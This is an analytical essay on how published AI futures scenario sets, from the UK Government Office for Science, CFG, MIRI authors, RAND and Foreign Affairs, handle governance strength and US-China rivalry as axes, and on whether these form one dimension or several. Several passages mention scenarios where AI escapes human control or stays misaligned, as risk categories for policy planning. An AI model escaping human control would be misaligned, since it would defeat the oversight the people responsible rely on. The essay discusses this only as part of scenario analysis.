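# Governance strength and great-power relations as dimensions of AI futures scenarios

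## What scenario axes are and what governance and rivalry mean here

A scenario set is a group of contrasting, internally consistent descriptions of the future that planners write to test their plans. Since 2023, governments and research groups have written several such sets about artificial intelligence (AI). Most vary how well governments govern AI and how well the United States and China get along. It is far from clear that either is a single quantity running from low to high, though both look like one, and a reader who assumes they are can draw the wrong lesson from a set.

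### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as an AI model passing a certain test by a certain date, whereas a scenario usually has no probability attached. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, describes five versions of 2030 without estimating how likely any of them is. Officials are supposed to test a policy by checking whether it would hold up in each future. *The Futures Toolkit*, the same office's handbook for civil servants, also calls this exercise wind tunnelling. A licensing scheme for large AI models might do well in a future where three companies make all the best models, but fail in one where anybody can download them.

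The Government Office for Science objects that traditional forecasting relies on past trends and so assumes that the world will stay broadly the same. Katzke (2024) made a fuller case against relying on forecasting alone in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, written for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk (x-risk) from AI. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Skilled forecasters normally start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, but many AI questions have no similar past events to count. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress found that the forecasters narrowly beat chance. Other analysts thought this assessment was too harsh, though they agreed that AI questions are harder than most. In a later tournament, experts and forecasters with strong track records debated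 the risk of extinction from AI for months without converging.

Katzke still sees a use for forecasts. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most work in some and fail in others, so someone has to judge which scenarios are more likely. Scenario planning helps to find the questions worth forecasting. That seems right, but it also points to a limit of the method. A minister given five scenarios without probabilities can learn that a policy fails in two of them, but not how likely those two are.

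### How planners choose axes

An axis is an important and uncertain variable whose values separate one scenario from another. To find candidates, the Government Office for Science recommends a workshop where participants list everything that might drive change in their policy area and chart each item by importance and certainty. They act now on items that are important and fairly certain, and set aside or track the unimportant ones. Axes come from the remaining items, the "critical uncertainties", which are both important and uncertain. For example, how fast AI will improve by 2030 makes a good axis, but whether it will improve does not, because improvement is important but close to certain.

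The simplest way to use axes is the two-by-two matrix. The group takes ten or more critical uncertainties and rewrites each as a line between two opposite outcomes, which need not be a good one and a bad one. It sorts the lines into two independent clusters and picks or builds one main axis from each. Crossing the two axes gives four quadrants, and the participants describe life in each. In a project on British society and net zero emissions, the office crossed an axis for economic growth and technical progress with one for social cohesion and trust in institutions. The four resulting worlds had names like "Slow Lane Society" and "Atomised Society".

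The two axes should be independent, because if they tend to move together, two of the four quadrants describe worlds that hardly anyone expects, and the matrix adds little to a single axis. A single axis can also combine things that don't always go together. The social axis in the net zero project combined shared housing, business support for emissions targets and public trust in government messages. A country could easily have the trust without the business support, and it would then have no obvious place on the axis. "Governance" has the same problem and covers even more things.

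### More than two axes

Morphological analysis allows more than two axes. Planners list every combination of values on the axes and remove those they judge inconsistent. For example, they could ask whether governments can make AI developers obey their rules, whether the United States and China treat each other's AI progress as a threat, and whether both countries are observing verified limits on AI development. These three yes-or-no questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2002) traces the method to the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky.

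| | Governments can enforce | US and China see a threat | Verified limits in force | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | keep |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | keep |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | keep |
| 4 | yes | no | no | keep |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | remove |
| 6 | no | yes | no | keep |
| 7 | no | no | yes | remove |
| 8 | no | no | no | keep |

The planner can compare answers two at a time instead of studying all eight rows. This takes 12 comparisons and rules out one pair, because a government that cannot make its developers obey can hardly be holding them to verified limits. Removing that pair deletes rows 5 and 7. Checking pairs saves no work with three axes, but combinations multiply as axes are added, while pairs grow much more slowly. Ritchey's example, on the future of Sweden's bomb shelters after the Cold War, has six axes with three or four values each, which makes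 2,304 combinations but only 201 pairs to judge. However, a pairwise check misses any contradiction that appears only when three values are combined.

Ritchey allows a pair to be removed if the two values contradict each other logically, are very implausible in practice, or are unacceptable to somebody. Planners should leave the last ground aside until they know what is possible. The wording of the questions also affects which rows remain. If the third question were "have both countries signed a treaty?", rows 5 and 7 would come back, since governments do sign things they cannot enforce. If the planner also ruled out threat together with limits, because rivals do not cooperate, the set would lose row 1, in which two wary and competent states police a deal. That future contains no contradiction, so removing it would depend on an assumption about how states behave, and the finished set would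 not show that anyone had made it.

Katzke thinks that direct reasoning about scenarios stops working at around four to six axes. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law had 486 possible combinations, so they considered the axes one at a time. Katzke points out that this can mislead because axes interact. For example, a later arrival of very powerful AI may look better when considered alone, but an earlier arrival might be preferable if such AI proves easy to make safe. Kilian and colleagues had 14 axes and more than 15 million combinations, so they surveyed experts and used software to find four clusters in the answers. Four clusters are manageable, but they depend on the quality of the expert forecasts, and doubts about such forecasts were a reason for using scenarios.

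### Six things people mean by governance

A planner who draws an axis from "weak governance" to "strong governance" could have any of six things in mind.

Regulatory capacity is a state's ability to learn what AI developers do, make rules about it and enforce them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government, and in April 2026 it examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. By the developer's own figures, the model was about as good as American models two months old. CAISI (2026) ran a wider range of tests, some non-public, and found it closer to an American model eight months old. A government without such testers has to rely on the developer's own figures. Testing is only the learning part of regulatory capacity, since it does not make developers change their models.

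Stringency is how much the rules demand on paper, whether or not anyone enforces them. CFG, the think tank that published *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, considered a case in which a leading AI company crosses a danger threshold in its own safety policy before the required protections are ready. In theory the company must then pause, but CFG was unsure whether it would pause or find a way to continue. A statute, like a company policy, can be strict on paper and still not be followed.

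Governance also varies in aim, meaning the harms or goals at which a government directs its rules and enforcement. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, CAISI's other tasks include tracking the adoption of foreign AI and looking for malign foreign influence, and its work serves an effort to advance American leadership. If the same testers instead studied whether chatbots harm children, the government's capacity would be the same but its governance would be quite different.

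Speed is how soon rules and institutions respond to change. The Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, when they were about two years old. It replaced them in June 2026. Between March 2024 and February 2026, the length of the software tasks that leading models could finish about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of work to 12 hours, according to figures from the evaluation group METR. That measure covers only software.

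A rule can also be strict, quick and well enforced but lack persistence, meaning that it doesn't outlast the government that made it. The Government Office for Science describes a shift in US policy between 2023 and 2025 from putting safety first to prioritising growth. A company deciding whether to hire a compliance department may care more about whether a rule will exist in three years than about what it requires today.

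International coordination is joint action by states, ranging from talks through shared standards to verified limits. In July 2026, British and American testers jointly examined the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) one week after the model's release. This was a mild form of coordination because neither government gave up any freedom to act.

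### Rivalry and coordination

In these scenarios, rivalry is the degree to which the United States and China treat each other's AI progress as a threat to be outpaced or stopped. Rivals can still coordinate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 while each kept an arsenal pointed at the other. Countries can also fail to coordinate with their allies, as when the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration sponsored by France at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, although China signed it.

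A single axis can mix governance and rivalry without making this obvious. The Government Office for Science has an axis called "global cooperation". Rivalry over military AI drives conflict at the bottom end, while at the top end nations agree on shared standards even though strategic competition and the militarisation of AI persist. It is sensible to allow that competition may continue after an agreement, but a middling score then doesn't show whether nations have become less hostile or have agreed on more standards.

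CFG instead asks whether rivalry has escalated and whether an agreement exists. Rivalry has escalated if both governments have launched projects worth over $10 billion to outpace each other. An agreement exists if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, have bound themselves to restrict the development of the most powerful models. All four combinations of answers then make sense, including one where the two countries do not much fear each other and never get round to a treaty. Rivalry surely makes agreement harder to reach, but not impossible, and rivals did at least talk at the Trump–Xi summits of 2026.

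### Why the United States and China

The United States and China dominate the scenarios because of models, chips and military weight. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes three American companies competing at the frontier, with dozens of Chinese firms building competitive models behind them. The chips come largely from Taiwan, and a Chinese blockade or invasion could cut them off. China is also developing its own chips, and in 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan trained a strong model entirely on Chinese ones. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and offence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's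 *Two Loops* (2026) treats the AI contest as one that will shape the global balance of power for decades.

Estimates of the American lead over China vary with the source and the unit of measurement. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months in spring 2026. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing export controls among the causes. The gap looks small in percentage terms. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

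These figures conflict less than they seem to. When models improve quickly and the best scores are close together, a difference of a few percent can take months to make up. The choice of test matters more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. CAISI's results call for some caution because it belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. But it fixed its list of tests in advance, and Epoch AI's average is close to its figure. The lag is most likely seven to nine months in general ability, with parity or better on particular tasks.

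The lag also changes over time. By December, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had taken 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a proprietary American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though it remained 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a separate index. CFG calls an American lead narrow if it is under a year, and every 2026 estimate given in months falls below that threshold.

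## How published AI scenario sets handle governance and rivalry

Some published scenario sets use governance and rivalry as axes, others mention them only in the narratives, and a few leave them out so that readers can decide what a government should do. These differences come mostly from how each group built its set and whom it wanted to advise.

### One axis for cooperation

The UK Government Office for Science built its first set quickly in 2023, for the AI Safety Summit that November. It consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and whether countries cooperate or come into conflict. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The office used morphological analysis to cut these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

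The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on every axis. The scores for global cooperation are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The 3 is for "AI Disappoints", which also has the lowest score for capability. So the set has no scenario with strong global cooperation, and none that combines even moderate cooperation with powerful AI.

The office left out largely benign futures because it wanted every scenario to give officials a problem to solve, which is sensible for a stress test. But it also recommended stronger international collaboration as a low-regret step, because problems are harder to manage when countermeasures are not global. This may well be true, but comparing these five scenarios cannot show it. The one with the best safety score, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", gets 5 for safety and 1 for cooperation.

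The June 2026 set has six axes. After comments from peer reviewers, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is distinct from how it affects their jobs. It renamed the geopolitical axis "Global cooperation" but did not split it. The axis runs from "international fragmentation and conflict", with AI supply chains disrupted, to "shared AI governance standards" alongside continuing competition, with supply chains fairly stable. The office chose these ends as the extremes of what it considered plausible by 2030, so the axis does not extend to verified limits on AI development.

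"Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows, scores 3. Governments increasingly use trade controls on AI inputs, and states frequently launch AI-enabled cyberattacks, but good defences stop the attacks from escalating. The office's account of cooperation in this scenario includes no joint action, so the score seems to reflect the absence of a crisis. In "Augmented Growth", whose themes are new to the 2026 set, allies do act jointly by agreeing on safety standards, though they struggle to verify compliance. They could do this even if the United States and China remained as hostile as ever.

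Neither set includes any action by the British government, an approach the office calls "policy off". This lets an official test a licensing scheme by adding it to each scenario, which would be harder if some scenarios already contained one. The drawback is that the sets have no axis for regulatory capacity, stringency or aim. Domestic rules still appear in the scenarios. In Slow Burn, legal liability is one of the things that limit adoption, and the trade controls are some government's policy. The office concedes that it would be implausible for the British government to do nothing before 2030.

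### Rivalry and agreement as separate questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) worked on its scenario set from August 2024 to April 2025. CFG says it began with 25 parameters, though its published lists contain 22, and it cut them to nine yes-or-no questions. It wanted questions that were as causally independent as possible and whose answers would change major decisions. It dropped public backlash, the 2024 American election and a Chinese move against Taiwan because they act mainly through other parameters, and job losses because they follow from other parameters.

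Seven of the nine questions concern technology and who leads in it:

- Can AI agents do ordinary office tasks reliably?
- Can AI at least triple the speed of AI research?
- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse?
- Can developers make AI share their goals even when people can no longer judge its work?
- Is the American lead over China under a year?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of its competitors?
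- Can anybody download a very powerful model?

The other two are the tests for rivalry and agreement, which CFG calls "Escalating US-China Strategic AI Rivalry" and "Multilateral AI Safety Agreement". A government can meet the rivalry test through a project worth over $10 billion, by nationalising domestic companies, or by forming a far-reaching public-private partnership, as long as both governments are seeking a decisive strategic advantage, such as the ability to undermine nuclear deterrence. The agreement test requires at least 20 countries or regions and a framework that either bans development above some threshold of computing power, risk or capability, or reserves such development for designated international companies.

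These tests are much easier to apply than a score of 3 for cooperation, because an analyst could look at the world in 2028 and answer yes or no. They are also demanding. If only Washington and Beijing agreed to cap their largest models, the answer on agreement would still be no, because 18 other countries or regions would be missing. If China launched a huge state project while the United States left the work to private companies, the answer on rivalry would also be no, even if relations between the two were very bad.

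Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. CFG looked for pairs and triplets of answers to exclude, and the four exclusions it lists would together leave 210 combinations. One removes scenarios in which powerful models can be downloaded but large-scale misuse doesn't occur, which CFG considers plausible but less useful to policymakers. Another removes scenarios in which alignment is unsolved and AI research isn't automated, because CFG thinks misalignment matters less without automated research.

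CFG's most important exclusion here is rivalry without automated AI research, which removes half of all the combinations that contain rivalry. CFG reasons that AI would probably not become an urgent matter of national security unless it were speeding up its own development. This substantial assumption about how governments behave could easily be wrong, since a government might spend $10 billion because it expects automated research, before it has seen any.

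The fourth exclusion rules out futures that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no agreement. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, because a company a year ahead of everybody is also a year ahead of China. But CFG counts the American lead as narrow whenever the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, which is also true when the American developer is behind. Read literally, the exclusion removes every future in which a Chinese developer gets a year ahead without an agreement, which CFG probably did not intend. CFG's explanation of the exclusion also describes the narrow lead as one of at least a year, which contradicts its definition.

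CFG grouped what was left into ten storylines and took comments from 20 experts in academia, civil society and government. The finished set has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG had first assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some feedback suggested that states might compete for years without fighting. "Arms Race" therefore ends either in "Hot War", with an invasion of Taiwan, or in "Multipolar World". The question about rivalry has the same answer in both endings, and none of the nine questions covers whether the two countries go to war, which is surely what a defence ministry would most want to know.

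In its published narratives, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the five scenarios approximate positions on a chart with only two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. Only the scenario names "Arms Race" and "Diplomacy" on the chart indicate that CFG had asked about rivalry or agreement.

None of the 22 listed parameters concerns a government's ability to regulate, but the stories do include regulation. In the ending "Decentralised Mayhem", a research collective strips the safeguards from a downloadable American model, and hackers use the results for mass cyberattacks. Enforcement is patchy and relations between the major powers get worse, but the United States, the European Union and China still rush through matching laws against publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These laws are a form of coordination,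 although they would not pass CFG's own test for an agreement because they restrict publication and not development.

### Four strategies and their risks

Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* to organise about 400 research questions. They drew partly on strategies others had proposed and did not use axes. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned mainly with AI escaping human control.

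In "Light-Touch", governments mostly leave AI companies alone, much as they did in 2025. In "US National Project", the US government races to build superintelligence (AI far better than experts at all cognitive work) and uses it to control AI development worldwide. In "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers hold each other back by threatening to interfere with dangerous projects. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then use them.

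Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks. One is "lock-in", in which harmful values or conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

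The ratings are the authors' judgement, and they openly prefer the Halt, calling the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous". They also believe that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default. A reader who thinks this unlikely would lower the first-column ratings for the National Project and Light-Touch, which would remove much of the Halt's advantage.

Even so, the risk ratings depend heavily on what a strong government is trying to do, which a single scale from weak to strong governance would hide. The government has far more control over AI in the National Project than in Light-Touch. The risk of misuse falls from high to low because fewer people can get hold of dangerous models, but the risks of war and lock-in both rise from mid to high. The Halt also needs powerful governments, yet it has the lowest ratings in the table because those governments use their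 power to stop the race instead of trying to win it.

It is hard to see which futures are missing from a scenario set without axes. In one missing future, a country regulates its own companies strictly but doesn't take over their work or join an international halt. Barnett and Scher mention softer forms of government involvement, but give no scenario for them or for a Chinese national project.

The four scenarios are also less separate than the table suggests. Barnett and Scher draw them as a tree in which one can lead to another. They have seen no credible account of how Light-Touch could last, because they expect governments to step in once AI affects national security. A National Project might switch to a Halt if its leaders decided that racing was too dangerous. Sabotage threats depend on each side monitoring the other's projects, and enough mutual monitoring could come to resemble an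 Off Switch. A planner who treated the four as rival forecasts for 2030 would miss the possibility that the world passes through three of them.

### Who gains power

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) use axes in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They looked for the futures with the largest effects rather than the most likely ones. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, and then revised them.

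The first axis is whether one actor or several develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task that people can. The second is who gains power as a result. This second axis has four values because the interviewees disliked reducing it to whether the United States wins or loses.

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
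|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The set is awkward for testing policies because its second axis is an outcome. An official can ask how well an export ban would work if advanced chips were cheap, but it makes little sense to ask how well it would work if the United States had gained power, since that was the ban's purpose. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their axes are not fully independent. The set is better suited to monitoring, because it lists the assumptions behind each outcome and an official can watch for signs that one is failing.

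Rivalry has no axis of its own but appears throughout the table. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China reach rough parity and compete for influence with little room for coordination. This counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States has lost its clear edge. The last column includes both a treaty and a possible war because either would, in theory, stop AGI. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident leads both countries to sign a treaty that restricts AGI and lets international monitors into their data centres, but each secretly continues to fund the work, though more slowly. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that it is falling behind for good and considers drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan.

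Domestic governance is one of the scenarios' assumptions. In "The New '90s", the US government takes direct control of AI development and finds policies that limit social disruption. In "The Wild Frontier", export controls fail and governments cannot stop models from spreading. Because these scenarios pair competent government with good luck, they offer little help in judging how much a competent regulator could achieve in unlucky circumstances.

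Allies play a larger part in this set than in most. In the coalition scenario, European regulators adopt a common approach with their American counterparts. The United States also needs the cooperation of countries such as Japan and South Korea to keep advanced chips from adversaries, because it does not control the supply chain alone. Pavel and colleagues warn that a split among the allies would undermine the whole scenario.

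### China's strategy as an axis

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, Foreign Affairs, January 2026) describes eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions. Can AI reach superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", excellent at some things and poor at others? Is it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing to the frontier, or saving its money in the expectation of copying others later? The article advises Washington, and Sullivan was US National Security Adviser until 2025.

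| World | Superintelligence possible | Catching up | China racing | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | yes | hard | yes | arms race or space race |
| Two | yes | hard | no | American dominance |
| Three | yes | easy | yes | all-out proliferation |
| Four | yes | easy | no | brief American dominance |
| Five | no | hard | yes | grinding innovation race |
| Six | no | hard | no | comfortable American lead |
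| Seven | no | easy | yes | race to spread AI systems abroad |
| Eight | no | easy | no | earlier contests such as 5G |

Sullivan and Feldman keep all eight worlds, although they accept that the axes affect each other. China's decision to race will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is improving and how hard it would be to catch up. American export controls can make catching up harder. World Two looks especially short-lived, since they expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence.

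China's strategy is an axis because China is America's main competitor at the frontier, and Sullivan and Feldman would add other countries if they became serious contenders. American strategy has no axis because the reader is supposed to choose it, which is much the same reason the Government Office for Science excluded British policy. The matrix therefore covers only China's side of the rivalry, and an official in Beijing would need a different one, with an axis for whether the United States was racing.

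The United States and China compete in all eight worlds, and the third axis is mainly about whether China puts its resources into the frontier or into spreading existing technology. In World Four, China isn't racing, but it still competes by selling cheap AI systems around the world and turning American breakthroughs into commodities.

Sullivan and Feldman treat agreements with China as options for Washington. In World One, they consider a mutual limit on AI development plausible but fragile, because the two sides distrust each other, verification is difficult and either could gain a great deal by cheating. They think a deal could be more viable in World Three, where China is also racing but superintelligence is easy to copy, so both countries have reason to fear that terrorists and rogue states will get it. If they are right, an agreement can become more likely even while China races just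 as hard. That is a reason to treat coordination and rivalry as separate dimensions, though it rests on their judgement of what the two governments would do.

Worlds Five and Seven also partly conflict with CFG's decision to exclude scenarios that have rivalry but no automated AI research. China races in both, even though superintelligence is out of reach. The conflict is only partial because AI might triple the pace of research and still hit a limit. But Pavel and colleagues also argue that beliefs about AGI's strategic value could drive conflict whatever the technology can do. CFG probably excluded too much, since a government can join a race because of a forecast.

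Unlike the other groups, Sullivan and Feldman want readers to assign odds to their scenarios. They advise policymakers to choose the world they think most likely, test each proposal against it, and hedge against the worst of the others. Intelligence agencies would track the three axes and revise the odds as evidence came in. Sullivan and Feldman do not estimate the odds themselves, which is the hardest part of the work.

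### The sets compared

Two newer sets cover matters that most of these leave in the background. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) presents four worlds and asks foreign policy experts how AI capabilities and the governance structures around them will affect the global order by 2035. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) presents four scenarios written with middle powers in mind, meaning states other than the United States and China that are powerful enough to affect how AI turns out.

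The table below covers the five sets whose construction this section has described in detail, using the 2026 version of the Government Office for Science set. "Axis" means that a set has an axis or yes-or-no question for the variable, and "shared axis" means that one axis combines the variable with another. "Story" means that the variable differs between scenarios but has no axis. "Choice" means that the set leaves the variable to the policymaker using the scenarios.

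| Set | Domestic capacity | Aim | Coordination | Rivalry | Middle-power action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | choice (UK) | choice (UK) | shared axis | shared axis | story |
| Centre for Future Generations | story | story | axis | axis | story |
| Barnett and Scher | story | story | story | story | no |
| Pavel and colleagues | story | story | story | story | story |
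| Sullivan and Feldman | choice (US) | choice (US) | choice (US) | axis (China only) | no |

Only CFG gives coordination and rivalry an axis each. None of the five has an axis for domestic capacity, aim or middle-power action.

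## Whether governance and great-power relations are one dimension or several

To simplify, a planner might put domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry on one line, running from "weak and racing" to "strong and cooperating". At the bottom, governments leave AI companies alone because the United States and China are racing. At the top, capable regulators work under an international agreement, and neither country sees the other's progress as a threat.

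### The case for one axis

Combining governance and great-power relations into a single dimension makes scenarios easy to explain to a minister and leaves the other axis of a two-by-two matrix free for something else, such as how fast AI improves. A single dimension would also be accurate if regulation, coordination and rivalry moved together, and there is a reasonable argument that they do.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri thinks this belief is wrong but widespread in American politics. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI, calling its requirements onerous and a threat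 to American leadership. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law. OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security.

Rivalry could weaken international agreements in the same way. A government that is afraid to slow its own companies is unlikely to promise other governments that it will, unless its rival makes the same promise. Abiri argues that this reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. If rivalry weakens both regulation and coordination, one axis captures most of what matters.

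Abiri sees something similar in China, though the evidence is more circumstantial because Beijing makes policy in private. A draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI would have required a licence in advance, but the final version dropped this, along with an unrealistic demand for truthful output. Companies still had to file their algorithms with the government, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". No American federal law of the time required as much. So rivalry may well have softened China's rules, but they remained strict, and a country that regulates strictly while racing does not fit on the single axis.

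### The six combinations that one axis loses

The single axis combines three yes-or-no questions: whether the government can learn what developers do and make them follow rules, whether it acts jointly on the matter with the other states concerned, and whether those states are rivals. The answers give eight combinations, but the axis includes only two. Real cases exist for the other six, although some come from outside AI.

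| Capable government | Joint action | Rivalry | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | top of the single axis |
| yes | yes | yes | United States and Soviet Union in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1970 |
| yes | no | yes | China's generative AI rules, 2023 |
| yes | no | no | United States refuses to approve thalidomide, 1960–61 |
| no | yes | yes | United States and China sign the Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
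| no | yes | no | 42 countries adopt the OECD's AI principles, 2019 |
| no | no | no | American and Chinese AI research, around 2015 |
| no | no | yes | bottom of the single axis |

The United States and the Soviet Union had firm control of their own nuclear material. Despite their rivalry, they worked together to limit their missiles in 1972 and to keep other countries from getting the bomb. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) builds on similar historical evidence that rivals can talk and cooperate. It compares more than 40 policy and company documents to find subjects on which the United States and China might do so.

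Thalidomide is a case of the opposite kind. The United States, West Germany and Britain were allies but had no joint system for approving drugs. The American system worked better, and its regulator kept the drug off the market while companies sold it in West Germany and Britain, where it caused severe birth defects.

The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain, in November 2023. This was two days after President Biden first ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and about two weeks after the United States tightened controls on chip exports to China. At the time, no federal agency had the power to stop a dangerous model. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on its AI principles when hardly any member had officials who could test an AI system, but its members were mostly on friendly terms.

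In 2015 neither the United States nor China had rules aimed at AI or any agreement about it, and relations between researchers were good. One of the most influential AI papers of that year came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. The US government began to weaken these ties in 2018 and investigated Chinese researchers working in America, as *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) recounts.

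These cases show that the combinations can occur, but not that they are common. Whether a case counts also depends on how the questions are worded. For example, signing the Bletchley Declaration would not count if the second question asked about verified limits.

### The British scores

Another way to approach the question is to see whether people who write scenarios keep these variables apart. Besides global cooperation, the Government Office for Science scores its 2026 scenarios for security, which covers whether AI stays under human control and how much damage malicious users do. The narrative headings give these scores:

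| Scenario | Security | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 1 | 1 |

The scores tend to move together, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line and 0 no linear relationship. Without Transformation Economy, the correlation rises to 0.96, so a single axis would describe the other four scenarios well.

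The office constructed all five points, so this pattern is not evidence that security and cooperation move together in the world. According to an annex, the office assumed that low cooperation is likely to reduce security, because countries adopt conflicting standards and race dynamics encourage them to neglect safety. It also assumed that high security requires international standards, because AI development is global. Writers who start from these assumptions will naturally produce scenarios in which the two scores rise and fall together.

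The correlation also rests on only five points, so changing one can shift it considerably. Randomly reassigning the five cooperation scores would give a correlation at least as high about one time in ten. "AI on a Knife Edge", the scenario that became Take-Off, originally scored 4 for safety and 2 for cooperation. The office lowered both scores to 1, partly to emphasize the theme of an AI race and partly because it had merged in another scenario about AI escaping control. Restoring the original scores would reduce the correlation to 0.54.

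The Government Office for Science also allows for a link in the other direction, where poor security could prompt cooperation. In its Augmented Growth scenario, earlier accidents and misuse lead countries to agree on standards. The scores for 2030 show only high security and high cooperation, so a planner who relied on them would miss the earlier failures that brought about the agreement.

Security is a poor proxy for domestic capacity. In Transformation Economy, AI systems mostly do as their operators intend because of successful technical research rather than regulation. The scenario's score of 1 for cooperation mostly reflects countries such as Britain coming to depend on foreign technology and losing bargaining power, rather than a race. It is the only scenario that breaks the pattern, partly because "cooperation" covers more than one thing.

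### How rivalry and regulation affect each other

Rivalry can lead to more regulation, even though it also gives politicians an argument against it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how American controls on chip exports grew. The Biden administration first restricted China's access to a narrow range of products in October 2022. Chips then reached China through smuggling and legal loopholes, and within about two years the government was trying to regulate large data centres and the spread of the most advanced models around the world. Rivalry produced a great deal of regulation here, but the capacity to enforce it didn't keep up, because Congress underfunded the responsible agency and left it with outdated computer systems.

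Security fears have also led to rules for American companies at home. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) attributes the early rules on reporting and testing the largest models to governments' national security worries, especially about cyber and biological weapons. Those worries are about dangerous AI in anybody's hands, but they are hard to separate from worries about rivals. Even the companies that warned the government about China asked it to build up its ability to assess powerful models. A planner who assumed that more rivalry means less regulation would have mispredicted much of this.

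Public support for regulating AI doesn't seem to be weaker in rival powers either. In a seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. Expressing support in a survey commits respondents to nothing, and neither Washington nor Beijing has to act on it. But the results suggest that both governments could regulate more without having to persuade a hostile public.

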